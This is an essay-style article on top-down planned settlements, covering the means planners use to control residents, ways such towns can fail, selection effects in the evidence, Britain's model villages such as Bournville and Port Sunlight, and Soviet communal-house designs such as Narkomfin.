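# Planned model towns and top-down designed settlements

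## What a designed settlement is and how one can fail

A designed settlement is a town, village or estate that someone other than its residents plans as a whole, with a way of life in mind for them. The planner may be an employer, a government, a charity, a property developer or, more recently, a technology firm. Rome founded colonies to hold conquered land, and in 1573 Philip II of Spain issued 148 ordinances on how to lay out and run new towns in the Americas. But most of the settlements people still argue about date from the nineteenth century or later, when factory owners began building villages for their workers and governments then took up the practice on a far larger scale. Forsyth and Peiser (2019), in *The British New Towns*, count 533 new towns from the twentieth century alone.

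Such counts depend on the definition. Forsyth and Peiser include comprehensively planned, fairly self-contained developments on new land that had passed 30,000 people by 2015 or 2016. In *Introducing the New Cities Map*, Yeo Thompson, Lockhart and Siame (2023) look for a central planner, a master plan, a mix of uses and a separate local administration. They include only projects with at least 100,000 residents, planned or actual, and find 353 announced between 1945 and 2021. A settlement is a designed one if its planner had a view of how the residents should live, which neither team asks about. A single housing estate can therefore qualify, while a large satellite town may barely qualify.

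Almost every modern town is partly planned, and much of that planning concerns streets and drains. In the 1970s a Tanzanian programme called Sites and Services marked out plots on the edges of cities, laid water pipes, sewers and roads, and then let people build their own houses for a small fee. It did not try to plan residents' domestic lives. Later research, which Yeo Thompson and colleagues cite, found that these districts had more regular streets, bigger buildings and better housing.

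Other planners build to shape how people eat, shop, worship, raise children and spend their free time. The Spanish ordinances called for towns where priests could preach to the native population. The Bolsover Company, which built two mining villages in Derbyshire in the 1890s, provided clubhouses, cricket pitches and bowling greens because it believed these would discourage drunkenness, gambling and bad language. The line between the two kinds of planning is blurry, since a sewer changes habits too. They differ mostly in how many everyday decisions the planner leaves to the household.

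### Five means of control

Wanting people to live in a certain way does not make them do it. A planner has five main means of bringing it about.

A founder can gain power over residents by owning the land and the homes. How much power depends on tenure, the legal terms on which a household holds its home. A family whose tenancy can end at short notice risks eviction if it ignores the founder's tastes, a risk that a family that owns its house doesn't face. A founder can also gain power by employing the residents. In a company town, the main employer also owns most of the housing and services, so a worker who loses the job may lose the house. In Mingo County, West Virginia, in 1920, coal operators evicted the families of miners who had joined the union.

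Leases or by-laws may also set rules of conduct about drink, noise, gardens or meetings. These rules are the most visible form of paternalism, which means directing people's lives for their own supposed good without leaving the decision to them. Layout is a less visible means of control. It forbids nothing, but it makes some things easy and others hard. For example, people will walk to a shop at the corner but drive to one three miles away. The last means of control is the power to change the plan. It gets less attention than the others and probably deserves more, because it determines how long a mistake lasts.

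In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two active responses to an organisation that disappoints its members. They can leave (exit), or stay and complain in the hope of improving matters (voice). In a designed settlement, how easily residents can leave depends on who owns the place and who employs them, while their complaints have an effect only if someone with the power to change the plan acts on them. A planner who owns the settlement, employs its residents and controls the plan faces little pressure to notice that something has gone wrong.

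The table places five of the best-known cases on these means of control.

| Settlement | Land and homes | Employer | Rules of conduct | Layout | Who could change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pullman, Illinois (from 1880) | The company | The same company | Company leases; saloons only outside the town | Homes, parks and shops in one planned group | The company, until a court ordered it to sell |
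| Bournville, England (from 1895) | The Cadbury family, later a trust | Cadbury, for some residents only | The founder urged thrift and sobriety | Low density, gardens, sports grounds | The founder, later the trust |
| British New Towns (from 1946) | Largely government development corporations | Many firms | Ordinary law and tenancy terms | Ample roads and open space, safer routes on foot | The corporations and the government |
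| Brasília (from 1957) | The state, which later sold the flats | Largely the state | The state decided who had a right to live there | Separate sectors and superblocks; driving easy, street life hard | The state |
| China's new towns (most since 2000) | State land, private developers | Many firms | Ordinary law | Superblocks, largely separated by income and tenure | Local government |

In the Pullman row, the same name appears in nearly every column, while the British and Chinese planners relied much more on layout. We can learn rather little about a town's street plan from trouble there if one firm is its landlord, employer and lawmaker.

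### Modernist planning

Twentieth-century modernist planners had the largest hopes for layout. They wanted to divide cities by function and build them as large blocks in open space. Their leading figure, the Swiss-French architect Le Corbusier, drew an ideal city for three million people in 1922 and a second, the Radiant City, in 1930. Their main forum was the Congrès Internationaux d'Architecture Moderne (CIAM), an association of modern architects that first met in 1928, and their best-known text is CIAM's *The Athens Charter* (1933).

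The Charter begins by criticizing industrial cities. Old districts held up to 1,500 people per hectare. Houses lined up along streets got little sun and a lot of noise. Journeys to work had grown too long, and motor traffic crowded streets made for horses. The Charter proposed dividing city life into four functions: dwelling, work, recreation and circulation ("transportation" in the English text). Each function would have its own sector, with a green belt between factories and homes. CIAM also recommended separate routes for walkers and cars, and high-rise flats set far apart to free land for open space.

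Once buildings no longer line the streets, the ordinary city block loses its purpose. Modernist planners replaced it with the superblock, a large residential block closed to through traffic, with its own shared facilities such as gardens and schools.

The anthropologist James Holston argues in *The Modernist City* that CIAM's architects wanted the new city to produce new habits, new kinds of association and a new daily life, as well as sunlight and traffic safety. This required a good deal of power. In Holston's reading, residents of the CIAM city could still buy and sell land, but the state would have the final say over it, and the planner would decide who got what under the master plan. Le Corbusier dedicated *The Radiant City* "to AUTHORITY" and did not much mind who held it. The doctrine appealed to communists, fascists and technocrats.

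Some historians think this picture relies too much on Le Corbusier. In their introduction to *Atlas of the Functional City*, Weiss, Harbusch and Maurer describe the 1933 congress, which met on a liner sailing between Marseille and Athens to compare 34 studies of existing cities. The delegates used the four functions as aids to analysis, stressed the interplay between them, and left any model city to later meetings. Ten years later, Le Corbusier published the Charter as his personal version of their conclusions. This account seems historically right, but it matters less for the cities themselves, because Le Corbusier's version was the one that became famous. Holston treats it as the model for Brasília, though he also notes how much it smoothed over.

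Near the end of the Charter, CIAM conceded that progress would be shaped by political, social and economic factors and "not, in the last resort, by questions of architecture". So its members did not suppose that good drawings were enough to get a city built, but they were much more confident about what would happen to people once they lived in one.

### Four meanings of failure

Kroll (2008), in *Brasilia or the Limits of Theory*, writes that the plan for the Brazilian capital "failed miserably". Yet the government built the city and people filled it. Kroll means that it did not become the classless place its planners had in mind, which is a serious charge, but a different one from saying that nobody would live there. The word "failure" covers at least four things:

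1. The planner never carried out the plan, or carried out only a fragment.
2. People would not come, or would not stay.
3. People came and stayed but lived otherwise than the planner intended.
4. People were worse off than they would have been without the settlement.

Unbuilt plans are common and mostly forgotten. The Dutch colonial government planned to make Bandung the capital of the East Indies, and had laid out avenues and put up government buildings before the Depression and the Second World War ended the project. Projects like this fail because of money, politics or luck, so their failure doesn't show how people would have lived in the finished place.

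Population is the easiest measure of a new settlement's success, but it is easy to measure too soon. Yeo Thompson and colleagues report that Asian new cities hold on average 240% more people than their planners expected, while those in sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa hold fewer than expected. They attribute the gap mainly to age, since the average sub-Saharan project was only 13 years old, and they conclude that many empty-looking cities will fill. That is plausible, but their method makes new cities look more successful than they are, because their database would normally include a town planned for 30,000 that grew to 300,000 but not one that stayed at 30,000.

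Judging whether people live as planners intended requires a record of the planners' aims and observations of how people live. Whether they are worse off depends on how they would have lived otherwise, which nobody can observe. It also depends on whose welfare counts. The site may already be inhabited, as Hong Kong was by some 7,000 people in several villages when Britain took possession in 1841, and a new town can serve its residents well at the expense of those it displaced.

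A settlement can fail in one of these four senses and succeed in the others. In a hypothetical example, a foundation builds a town called Tarnbury for 20,000 people, who are meant to eat together in neighbourhood halls, do without cars and spend their evenings in clubs. Fifteen years later, every building in the plan is standing and there is a waiting list for homes. But the dining halls have become gyms and a carpet shop, families eat in front of the television, and cars cover the lawns. The residents are healthier than they were before they moved there, and the town is known to be the reason. Tarnbury has failed as a design for living but succeeded in the other three senses.

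A second version of Tarnbury differs in two details. The foundation leaves kitchens out of the flats, and it employs most of the residents, who would lose their homes if they quit. The halls are full every night, so this town succeeds by the founders' own test, but its residents may well be worse off than those in the first.

Real cases are seldom this clear-cut, but some come close. Forsyth and Peiser list many goals that the British New Towns missed: jobs lagged behind housing, the social mix was often unbalanced, and services arrived late. They also report that roads, houses and open space were better than in either council housing alone or private developments of the time.

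### Why famous failures mislead

Most people could name two or three planned towns that went wrong but would struggle to name one that did tolerably well. A town gets into books and documentaries because something dramatic happened there or because a well-known architect designed it. Forsyth and Peiser's inventory lists 533 towns. Well over 100 are in Russia, and more than half of the 533 were built to house workers in mining, other industries or military research. Few have any reputation abroad. The British towns had an influence far beyond their numbers, partly because foreign planners could easily visit them and read about them in English. Scholarship does not correct this imbalance. Yeo Thompson and colleagues find that work on recent new cities consists largely of critical case studies of single projects.

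The inventories can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but they do show that the dozen notorious cases are a tiny and unusual sample. Forsyth and Peiser left out towns that never reached 30,000 people, which excludes many of the places that failed to attract residents. The New Cities Map includes projects that exist only on paper, and it is the work of the Charter Cities Institute, a nonprofit devoted partly to new cities.

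Comparisons between residents and outsiders can also mislead because of selection effects, which are differences that come from who moved in or stayed rather than from the place itself. If the tenants of a model village drink less and live longer than workers in the nearby city, the village may have improved their habits and health, or the employer may have picked sober, healthy tenants and the drinkers may have moved out.

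Research on ordinary neighbourhoods shows that differences in who moves to a place can be mistaken for effects of the place itself. Under a legal settlement, Chicago's Gautreaux programme moved Black families from public housing to the suburbs or to other parts of the city. An early study found employment 14 percentage points higher among the women who had moved to the suburbs. A longer follow-up found little systematic effect, and the families sent to the suburbs turned out to have differed from the others at the start.

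A later experiment, Moving to Opportunity, enrolled 4,604 families from public housing in poor districts of five American cities between 1994 and 1998. A lottery gave some families a voucher usable only in low-poverty areas, some an ordinary housing voucher, and some nothing. Adults' health improved, and children who moved while young earned more when they grew up, but the adults' own work and earnings did not detectably change. Harding, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Contradictory Experimental and Non-Experimental Estimates of Neighborhood Effects on Economic Outcomes*, then analysed the same families as if there had been no lottery, comparing those who lived in better and worse areas. These estimates resembled those from a national household survey, in which better neighbourhoods seem to raise adults' earnings. They tested most of the other explanations for the difference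 from the lottery results and found no clear support for them. The likeliest remaining explanation is selection, meaning that adults who would earn more anyway tend to live in better areas, although they could not quite rule out that the moves themselves had disrupted people's working lives.

There is still good evidence that surroundings can change a habit. Althoff, Ivanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Countrywide natural experiment links built environment to physical activity*, followed 5,424 users of a step-counting app through 7,447 moves between American cities. People who moved to much more walkable cities took about 1,100 more steps a day, and those who moved the other way took fewer by a similar amount. Steps did not rise after moves between equally walkable cities, as they should have if the movers had simply resolved to get fit. However, Althoff and colleagues could observe only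 three months, and walking is an easier habit to shift than how a family eats or prays.

Researchers studying designed settlements rarely have evidence as good as a lottery or a before-and-after record. They usually rely on post-occupancy studies, which ask how people use and judge a place after moving in. These studies miss people who were unhappy and have already left, so if two towns are equally disappointing, residents will seem more satisfied in the one that is easier to leave.

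## The case for improving people through their surroundings: Saltaire, Bournville and Port Sunlight

The founders of Britain's model villages thought that industrial towns were making people ill and immoral, and that a well-built place could make them healthier and more moral. Their argument goes back to Robert Owen, who took over the management of the cotton mills and village of New Lanark, in Scotland, in 1800. In *A New View of Society*, a set of essays written in 1812 and 1813, Owen claimed that people with influence could give any community "any general character, from the best to the worst". He argued that thieves and drunkards had learned their habits from the circumstances they grew up in, so it was unjust to punish them and more useful to change the circumstances. If England's judges had grown up in the London slum of St Giles, he thought, some of them would already have been to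 prison or the gallows. Ian Donnachie, in *Robert Owen*, quotes the critic William Hazlitt's verdict on the essays: "It may be true but it is not new." But Owen also said he had tried the idea at New Lanark, which had more than 2,000 people.

Owen's predecessor, David Dale, housed about 500 children from workhouses and charities in clean, airy rooms, fed them well, kept a surgeon and hired good teachers. But the children started in the mill at six, seven or eight years old and worked from six in the morning until seven at night, with lessons afterwards. Many grew up stunted, and many ran away. By Owen's account, good living quarters could not make up for a thirteen-hour working day.

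Owen changed much more than the buildings. He stopped employing children under ten and gave them free schooling. He improved the houses and streets, sold food, fuel and clothes cheaply, and gradually removed the pubs near people's homes. He made theft harder to commit and easier to detect, had supervisors show their disapproval of drinking, and fined couples for sex outside marriage. He reported that after sixteen years there was no drunkenness in the streets and hardly anyone had needed to be punished by law.

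The evidence for this comes mostly from Owen, who was promoting a national scheme at the time. Selection effects could work in either direction. Few respectable Scots would work in a cotton mill, so Dale had taken whoever would come, and Owen did not inherit an especially well-behaved workforce. But he then stopped taking workhouse apprentices and encouraged settled families to move in, so the sober villagers of 1813 were not all the same people as the drunken villagers of 1800. And because he changed work, schooling, shopping and policing together, nobody can say how much the better houses contributed.

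Owen also made a business case, telling other manufacturers that money spent on workers, whom he called "living machines", was returning more than 50 per cent at New Lanark and would soon return 100. In the same address, he argued that manufacturers should treat their workers well because the workers were "so entirely at your mercy".

### Why an employer should build

By the end of the century employers were arguing more fully that crowded, airless housing made people ill and that a man with nothing to do at home went to the pub. Workers could not buy anything better because hardly anyone was building it. William Alexander Harvey (1906), in *The Model Village and Its Cottages*, blamed the speculative builder, who often sold houses at a bare profit to create ground rents and had no reason to care how long they lasted, since somebody else would pay for the repairs. City councils had done little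 better. The Spectator (1906) reported that Birmingham had spent £550,000 clearing 45 acres, which displaced 6,500 people, and had rehoused 950.

An employer could break this deadlock because he had more to gain from a good house than an ordinary landlord, who earned only the rent. He also benefited if his tenant was healthy and arrived at work sober, so he could afford to build better houses than the market did. I think this is the strongest part of the founders' case, and it does not depend on their being unusually kind. But the employer got this extra benefit only while the tenant worked for him, which gave him a reason to tie the house to the job.

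### Saltaire and Port Sunlight

In 1851 Titus Salt, a Bradford textile manufacturer, began building a huge mill outside the city, followed by a village, Saltaire, for its workers. Salt owned the houses, employed most of the householders and decided what the village should contain. He provided schools, baths, a hospital and almshouses, and allowed no pubs. He had nearly all the means of control that George Pullman later had in Illinois.

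William Lever, a soap manufacturer, began Port Sunlight in 1888 on marshy land near the Mersey. By 1914 he had built 800 houses for 3,500 people, all employees and their families, and added schools, a church, a cottage hospital, a concert hall and an open-air swimming pool. Lever supervised the plan himself and relied on layout more than Salt had. Many houses stood on just one side of the road, facing grass or trees, and an early observer quoted on The Victorian Web thought the resulting sense of privacy had "moral value". According to *Imagining corporate culture* (Rowan, 2003), the architecture, which recalled an idealised English past, also helped Lever build loyalty to the company.

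Lever called his system "prosperity sharing". He treated the village's houses and amenities as the workers' share of the profits, in place of cash. He told them they would only spend cash on "bottles of whisky, bags of sweets, or fat geese at Christmas".

A better argument than this rather insulting one is that no family can buy a park or a concert hall with its Christmas bonus, so if workers want such things, somebody has to pool the money. But the employer need not decide how to spend it. Lever mostly kept that decision for himself, though he gave way over the village inn, which opened as a temperance house and got a licence after the residents voted for one. Workers also lost more by leaving under prosperity sharing, because they could take savings with them but not their share of amenities such as the swimming pool.

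In 1909 Lever added a co-partnership scheme that gave employees dividend-paying certificates. The *Report on profit-sharing and labour co-partnership in the United Kingdom* shows that the certificates carried little power, since Lever and his son held all the ordinary shares and the company's other directors were the scheme's trustees. At the majority shareholder's request, the trustees could also issue certificates to benefit the village church, schools, clubs and parks.

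Socialists disliked this, but they did not accuse Lever of hiding his motives. *Soap, Socialism and T. P. O'Connor* (1909) mocks the public for believing in Lever's "bubbling benevolence" when he had repeatedly said that the village was sound business. Other socialist critics held that such schemes disguised the conflict between capital and labour without ending it.

Lever's defence began from the same facts. He said that the firm got its money back through the better health and efficiency of its workers. The Manawatu Herald's *Shorter Hours and Copartnership* (1919) reports his denial that co-partnership was charity, along with his plan for a six-hour working day. This answers the charge of condescension but raises a more serious objection. If the village was part of what the workers had earned, rather than a gift that Lever could reasonably choose for them, it is hard to see why he should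 decide how to spend it.

The firm's prosperity did not reach everyone who produced it. From the early twentieth century, Lever set up plantations in the Belgian Congo and the Solomon Islands to obtain cheap ingredients for soap. Port Sunlight Village Trust, the charity that now looks after the village, acknowledges growing evidence of forced labour and racial violence at plantations like these. I can't see a good reason to leave those workers out when adding up the benefits of Port Sunlight.

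### Bournville

George Cadbury, a Quaker chocolate manufacturer, had taught working men in a Sunday adult school in Birmingham. *Life of George Cadbury* (Gardiner, 1923) records that he used to say this experience had made Bournville possible. Cadbury had concluded that the lack of anything healthy to do in their spare time held these men back most. They tired of carpentry and other indoor hobbies, and he thought that nobody who worked all day in a factory should spend the evening in a club room or a pub. So when he began the village in 1895, next to the factory his firm had moved out of Birmingham in 1879, he planned it around gardening.

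Each cottage had about 600 square yards of garden, which Harvey, the village's architect, thought was as much as most men could manage. In tests in 1901, the average garden produced 1s. 11d. worth of food a week after expenses. Rents started at 4s. 6d. a week, so a garden like that could cover about two-fifths of the rent on the cheapest cottage. This is a good example of control through layout, because tenants didn't have to grow food but saved money if they did.

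Harvey reported that nearly every householder gardened and that the village had no licensed premises, and he took this as evidence that gardens reduce drinking. The evidence is weak, because people who wanted a pub nearby had little reason to move there.

Cadbury gave up two means of control that Salt and Lever kept. He let people live in Bournville without working for him, so a tenant could fall out with the firm and keep his home. In a private census of 1901, only 41 per cent of householders worked in Bournville; 40 per cent worked in Birmingham and the rest in villages nearby. In 1900 he also handed the estate, by then 313 houses on 330 acres, to the Bournville Village Trust, which was legally independent of the company. It was less independent of the family, since Cadbury chaired it until he died in 1922 and his widow Elizabeth succeeded him.

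### Were people healthier at Bournville?

Bournville's admirers could soon cite health statistics in its favour. The village had lower death and infant mortality rates than Birmingham, and its children were taller. This is the founders' strongest evidence, because deaths and heights are harder to exaggerate than good behaviour. But these were comparisons between two populations at one time, and nobody had followed the same families before and after they moved.

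The overall death rate is the least useful of the three measures because it depends heavily on age, and a new village full of young families has few old people. Infant mortality avoids that problem, but a village has few births. If 313 houses held 1,500 people and 40 babies were born each year, a single death would change the rate by 25 per thousand, so a low rate over a year or two could easily be due to chance.

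Even many years of figures would not remove the effect of selection. The 1901 census found factory workers, clerks, commercial travellers, mechanics, carpenters and bricklayers at Bournville, people who could usually pay a regular rent, while Birmingham's average included families who could not. *A Study in Housing Reform*, an admiring article of the period, praised the village for preventing overcrowding. This must have been good for the residents' health, but it also kept out large families who could afford only a small house, and they would have raised the death rate.

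Infant mortality and height both differed widely between classes. The *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Acton* (1906) shows that in this district west of London, three-roomed homes made up 18 per cent of dwellings but had 42 per cent of infant deaths, while homes with five or more rooms made up half of dwellings and had 34 per cent. The three-roomed homes had more than three times as many deaths per home, though they may also have held more babies. The medical officer warned that overcrowding was not the only cause. *Food Health and Income*, a study of British diets, found that thirteen-year-old boys at Christ's Hospital, a charitable boarding school, were on average 2.4 inches taller than boys at council schools. A height gap of an inch or two between Bournville's children and those of a poor Birmingham ward could therefore have existed before anyone moved.

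Still, Bournville probably did make people healthier, though by much less than the raw comparison with Birmingham suggests. Its houses were sound and uncrowded, its air was cleaner than the city's, and its tenants grew vegetables. Adults' health also improved in Moving to Opportunity, the American housing lottery. A fairer test would have compared Bournville's residents with Birmingham families of similar age, trade and income. Even a clear result would have supported only half of Owen's theory, since better health would not show that the village made people more honest or sober.

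### After the founders

Salt died in 1876, and his firm failed in 1892. New owners kept the mill running, but in 1933 they sold the houses to a property company, which sold many of them on to individual buyers. The mill closed in 1986 and later reopened as galleries, shops and offices. Saltaire now has many owners and tenants rather than a single landlord, and alcohol is sold there. Bradford's city council governs the village, which has strict conservation rules because it is a World Heritage Site.

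Port Sunlight stayed a company village for much longer. Lever died in 1925 and his firm became part of Unilever four years later, but only employees and their families lived in the village until the 1980s, when the company began selling houses on the open market. In 1999 Unilever set up the village trust, which manages the public spaces and many of the rented homes.

Bournville changed least. Cadbury's firm merged with Fry in 1919 and with Schweppes in 1969, and the American food company Kraft bought it in 2010. These deals did not include the village, because it belonged to the Bournville Village Trust rather than the firm. The trust's estate has grown to about 7,800 homes, and it still approves or rejects plans to alter houses. Shops on the original estate still may not sell alcohol, although a sports pavilion has had a members' bar since the late 1940s. The trust also studied housing elsewhere,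 and its *When We Build Again* (1941) examined how people lived and worked across Birmingham.

The trust and the mixture of tenants explain some of Bournville's good name. The trust protected the estate from takeovers, and the mixture meant that a strike or a dismissal at the factory did not threaten every home in the village. But they can't explain why the place is pleasant to live in, because Saltaire and Port Sunlight are pleasant too, though Saltaire lost its single owner and Port Sunlight remained in company hands for a century. All three have solid houses and easy access to a large city. They also survived, unlike Ripley Ville, which a dyeworks owner began in Bradford in 1866 and which was demolished about a century later and is now little known.

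Bournville is also a poor test of Owen's theory because people with other jobs and other choices could move in and out freely. Those who stayed were largely those who already liked the life Cadbury had in mind. An employer with more power over his tenants could have learned more about whether a place can change people, but he would have had to make it hard for the others to leave.

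## The case for remaking daily life by plan: Soviet communal houses and socialist cities

Soviet planners had more power over residents than any factory owner did. The state nationalised urban land in 1918, and by 1928 it employed most industrial workers and put up most large new buildings. Its planners also wanted a bigger change. Whereas George Cadbury hoped that a man with a garden would drink less, many Soviet reformers hoped to take over most of what a family does at home, and some expected the family itself to disappear.

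Soviet advocates of communal houses wanted to remake *byt*, the Russian word for everyday life, including meals, clothes, furniture and family habits. They started from Marx's view that material conditions shape what people think. By that reasoning, workers who moved into old middle-class flats would pick up old middle-class habits, whatever the Party taught them at meetings. *Spatial Revolution* (Crawford 2022) treats Leonid Sabsovich, an economist in the state's industrial planning body, as the central figure in the debate. "We need to remake man," Sabsovich wrote. He thought this difficult but feasible, because people who live amid rapid change learn to change with it. The theory is close to Robert Owen's, but Sabsovich wanted to create a new kind of person, whereas Owen wanted sober and honest workers, who already existed.

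Advocates of communal houses used the private kitchen as their main example. A woman who came home from the factory to cook, wash and mind children had no time left for study or politics. In 1927 the architect Zaborskaia warned a Party congress against building socialist industry alongside apartments with "the same old kitchens, the same troughs, and the same washtubs". Leon Trotsky thought the state should at least relieve women of housekeeping and childcare. Alexandra Kollontai, who had run the Party's women's department, went further and expected the family to wither away once it had no work left to do.

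The economist Stanislav Strumilin added an economic argument. He calculated that a home-cooked meal of 1,000 calories had cost 39.7 kopecks in 1927, including 15 kopecks for the housewife's time, and that an industrial kitchen could make it for less. Nearly two-fifths of the cost of home cooking was therefore unpaid work, so the case for the canteen depended on what the woman did with the time she saved. If a canteen meal cost 30 kopecks, for example, the country would gain when she took a paid job, but a family in which she stayed at home would pay more than before. Kopp (1981) points out in *Housing for the Masses* that the state's motives shifted at about this time, as unemployment gave way to labour shortages under the first Five-Year Plan and freeing women from housework became a way to staff the factories.

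Many city people already shared a kitchen because of the housing shortage rather than on principle. The official standard was nine square metres of living space per person, but Muscovites had an average of 5.2 in 1927. The authorities had put several families into each large old flat, usually with one room per family and a shared kitchen. These flats, or *kommunalki*, were notorious for quarrels. In a communal house (*dom-kommuna*), by contrast, paid staff would do the cooking and laundry, and the architect would design the shared rooms for communal use.

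### Rival plans for a socialist town

The government approved the Five-Year Plan in April 1929. It planned to build 87 new towns for about five million people over ten years, but it had not agreed on what a socialist town should look like.

Sabsovich wanted to replace existing cities and villages with towns of about 30,000 to 60,000 people, made up mainly of large communal houses. Children would live apart from their parents in homes run by specialists. Since both husband and wife would work, he reckoned the state could spend twice the usual housing allowance on each couple and put the extra into shared services.

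The architect Moisei Ginzburg led a modernist group called OSA and headed housing research for the Russian republic's Building Committee. Buchli (1998), in *Moisei Ginzburg's Narkomfin Communal House in Moscow*, describes the communal house this team designed in 1929 for a thousand people. Each adult would have a sleeping cabin of six square metres, and each pair of cabins would share a shower, sink and toilet. People would eat, exercise, read and relax in common rooms. Children under eight and those from eight to sixteen would have separate groups. Two of the committee's architects, Mikhail Barshch and Vyacheslav Vladimirov, did not go as far as Sabsovich on children. According to The Charnel-House's *Mikhail Barshch’s housing-communes in Moscow 1928-1930* (2014), they put the children's home and schools inside the complex so that children would not grow up cut off from adults.

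The sociologist Mikhail Okhitovich classed the communal house with prisons and barracks. He proposed to do without towns and scatter the population along roads and power lines in small, light, movable houses. Residents would still share canteens and other services, located some distance away near the main roads. A couple would have two linked cells, each with its own front door. If spouses or friends fell out, they could dismantle their houses and rebuild them elsewhere. Okhitovich won over Ginzburg and most of OSA. In a scheme for the new steel city of Magnitogorsk, he and three architects promised "a commune of homes" instead of a communal house.

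Okhitovich and Sabsovich agreed that people should stop cooking and washing at home, but they differed over how easily a resident could get away from the neighbours. Okhitovich's house was itself designed to allow what Hirschman calls exit, whereas a resident who disliked one of Sabsovich's communal houses could move only to another communal house.

Nikolai Miliutin, the Russian republic's finance commissar, took a middle course. His linear city would run in long parallel strips, with a green belt between the factories and the homes, so that people could live near their work and the town could grow at its ends. The homes would have no kitchens, but he criticised comrades who left people nothing private except a place to sleep, and accused them of turning the home into "a mere toilet".

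The cheapest proposal came from Yuri Larin, an old Bolshevik active in the housing cooperatives, who doubted that the state could afford new factories and new cities at the same time. He wanted groups of volunteers to knock out the private kitchens and bathrooms in existing buildings and turn the space, about a fifth of the total, into dining rooms and kindergartens.

### Kuzmin's timetable

Nikolai Kuzmin, an architecture student in Tomsk, designed the strictest version for coal miners in the Siberian town of Anzhero-Sudzhensk. Nędza-Sikoniowska (2020), in *Project of a house-commune for Anzhero-Sudzhensk*, traces his method to the Soviet enthusiasm for Taylorism, the American practice of timing each movement a factory worker makes. Kuzmin timed home life the same way. The miners would wake at 6.00, exercise at 6.05 and wash at 6.15, and he drew up similar schedules for every age group and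 both sexes. They would pool all their wages, eat the same food and wear the same clothes as others of their age. Each age group would sleep in its own part of the complex, with children away from their parents, and the club would be at the centre.

Kuzmin expected people to object to his timetable. "Man is not an automaton," he wrote, and he said that the timetable was only meant to help him arrange the rooms. This defence is fair up to a point, since any architect of a hostel has to guess how many people will want a shower at once. But Nędza-Sikoniowska doubts that the timetable was only a drawing aid, because the building would have stopped people from planning their own day. If a canteen for 1,000 people has 250 seats because the architect counted on four sittings, a miner who gets hungry at the wrong time will find no seat and will have to eat when the architect planned.

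Nobody built Kuzmin's commune. Kopp, who is sympathetic to the reformers of the 1920s, concedes that some of the more radical schemes could have ended in catastrophe if anyone had carried them out.

Even the milder communal houses had rules. In one set that Kopp quotes, members promised to learn to read within a year, to leave their old furniture and kitchen utensils behind and to keep no icons. It also barred drunkards, hooligans and bigots. Organisers intended the first houses for politically committed workers from a single plant, so even if a commune had succeeded, the choice of residents might have explained its success, as at Bournville.

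### The Narkomfin building

The best test of these ideas that anyone built is Narkomfin, an apartment block in Moscow for the staff of Miliutin's finance commissariat. Ginzburg designed it with Ignati Milinis between 1928 and 1930 for about 200 people, half of whom would keep running their households in the old way.

Those families got flats with kitchens. The nine type K flats each had two floors, with a tall living room, two bedrooms, a bathroom and a small separate kitchen. Two larger versions also had a dining room, and Ginzburg's family took one. Type 2-F also had a full kitchen and bathroom, and walls and doors separated its rooms, much as in a pre-revolutionary flat.

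The 24 flats of type F were for single people and for couples who had no children or had placed their children in the nursery. Each flat had a living room, a sleeping niche, a toilet and a shower, but no kitchen. A small niche could hold a stove for making tea or reheating food. If the occupants were not ready to give up cooking, the management could fit a compact kitchen unit there and remove it later. Four dormitory units went on the roof beside a penthouse that Miliutin designed for himself. Buchli remarks that it is hard to explain a commissar's penthouse and a labourer's room as stages on the way to communism.

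A covered bridge led from the flats to a communal block with a kitchen, dining room, library and gymnasium. The laundry had its own building. The plans also included a round nursery, which was never started.

Ginzburg called Narkomfin a transitional building. Kopp explains that Ginzburg wanted to create conditions in which people would choose collective life, without forcing anyone into it. Residents of the F flats could cook simple food at home or get a hot meal across the bridge, and the wide, well-lit corridor leading there gave neighbours a place to stop and talk. Ginzburg's grandson Alexey, also an architect, told Metropolis that the idea of Narkomfin as a commune is mere gossip. The building was indeed nothing like Kuzmin's project, but its mixture of flats still favoured collective life. Buchli argues that the architects included family flats because they thought the change would be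 difficult, and that they expected residents to eventually move to F flats.

When Ginzburg reviewed the results in 1932, the communal kitchen was working, but most residents ate in their own flats. This counts less against the communal kitchen because about half of the residents had full kitchens, though those eating at home probably included some who had only a kitchen niche. The laundry worked as he had intended and stayed open until the 1960s. Shared childcare was so popular that the children, who had no nursery building, took over the free space in the communal block, including the gymnasium, rest area and summer dining room. Some of them slept on its roof in summer.

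These residents seem to have welcomed help with washing and children much more than communal meals. The evidence comes from one building full of civil servants in its first two years, and Ginzburg was reporting on his own work. Still, the pattern makes sense, because few people enjoy laundry and a machine shared with strangers does it just as well, whereas a family meal is also a time for parents and children to be together.

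Later changes to the building are weak evidence of what its residents wanted. The government turned the communal block over to other uses, including a print shop, and sealed the bridge to make dormitories for labourers. In the mid-1930s builders filled in the open space under the flats with six ordinary apartments. After Stalin's death a residents' committee asked for the shared services to be restored in time for the revolution's fiftieth anniversary in 1967, and the authorities refused.

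Ivan Nikolaev went further than Ginzburg with the student commune he built for 2,000 people at Moscow's Textile Institute between 1929 and 1931. Two students shared a sleeping cabin of about five square metres and were supposed to do nearly everything else in common rooms. A student magazine soon complained that the building was "just a furnished lodging, a banal canteen" and not an exemplary commune. Soviet journals often printed such criticism to spur people on, so the complaint may be exaggerated. The building continued to house students until 1996, long after efforts to make them live communally had ended.

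### Why the Party turned against the communal house

On 16 May 1930 the Party's Central Committee passed a resolution on the reform of daily life. It attacked "semifantastical" attempts to reach socialism in one leap, including proposals to rebuild cities entirely at state expense, raise children away from their parents, abolish the family and forbid people to cook at home. The Committee said these plans ignored the country's resources and the population's readiness, and would discredit the whole idea. It still wanted shared laundries, bathhouses, dining rooms and day care, but families were to keep their own homes and bring up their own children.

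The Committee had a good case on cost, at least against Sabsovich, who wanted to rebuild every Soviet town within about fifteen years while the government was putting all it could into steel and machinery. Its case against the communal house itself is weaker. Ginzburg's team had divided the volume of a building by its usable floor area to see how much construction each square metre required. Small flats did badly on this measure because even a tiny flat needs a bathroom and an entrance. The team found that a conventional layout around a staircase was best for flats of more than 50 square metres. Their F type, with low ceilings over the bed and bath and one corridor for every two floors, brought small flats down to the same ratio as a 54-square-metre flat. Such flats might have eased the housing shortage if the state had built more of them.

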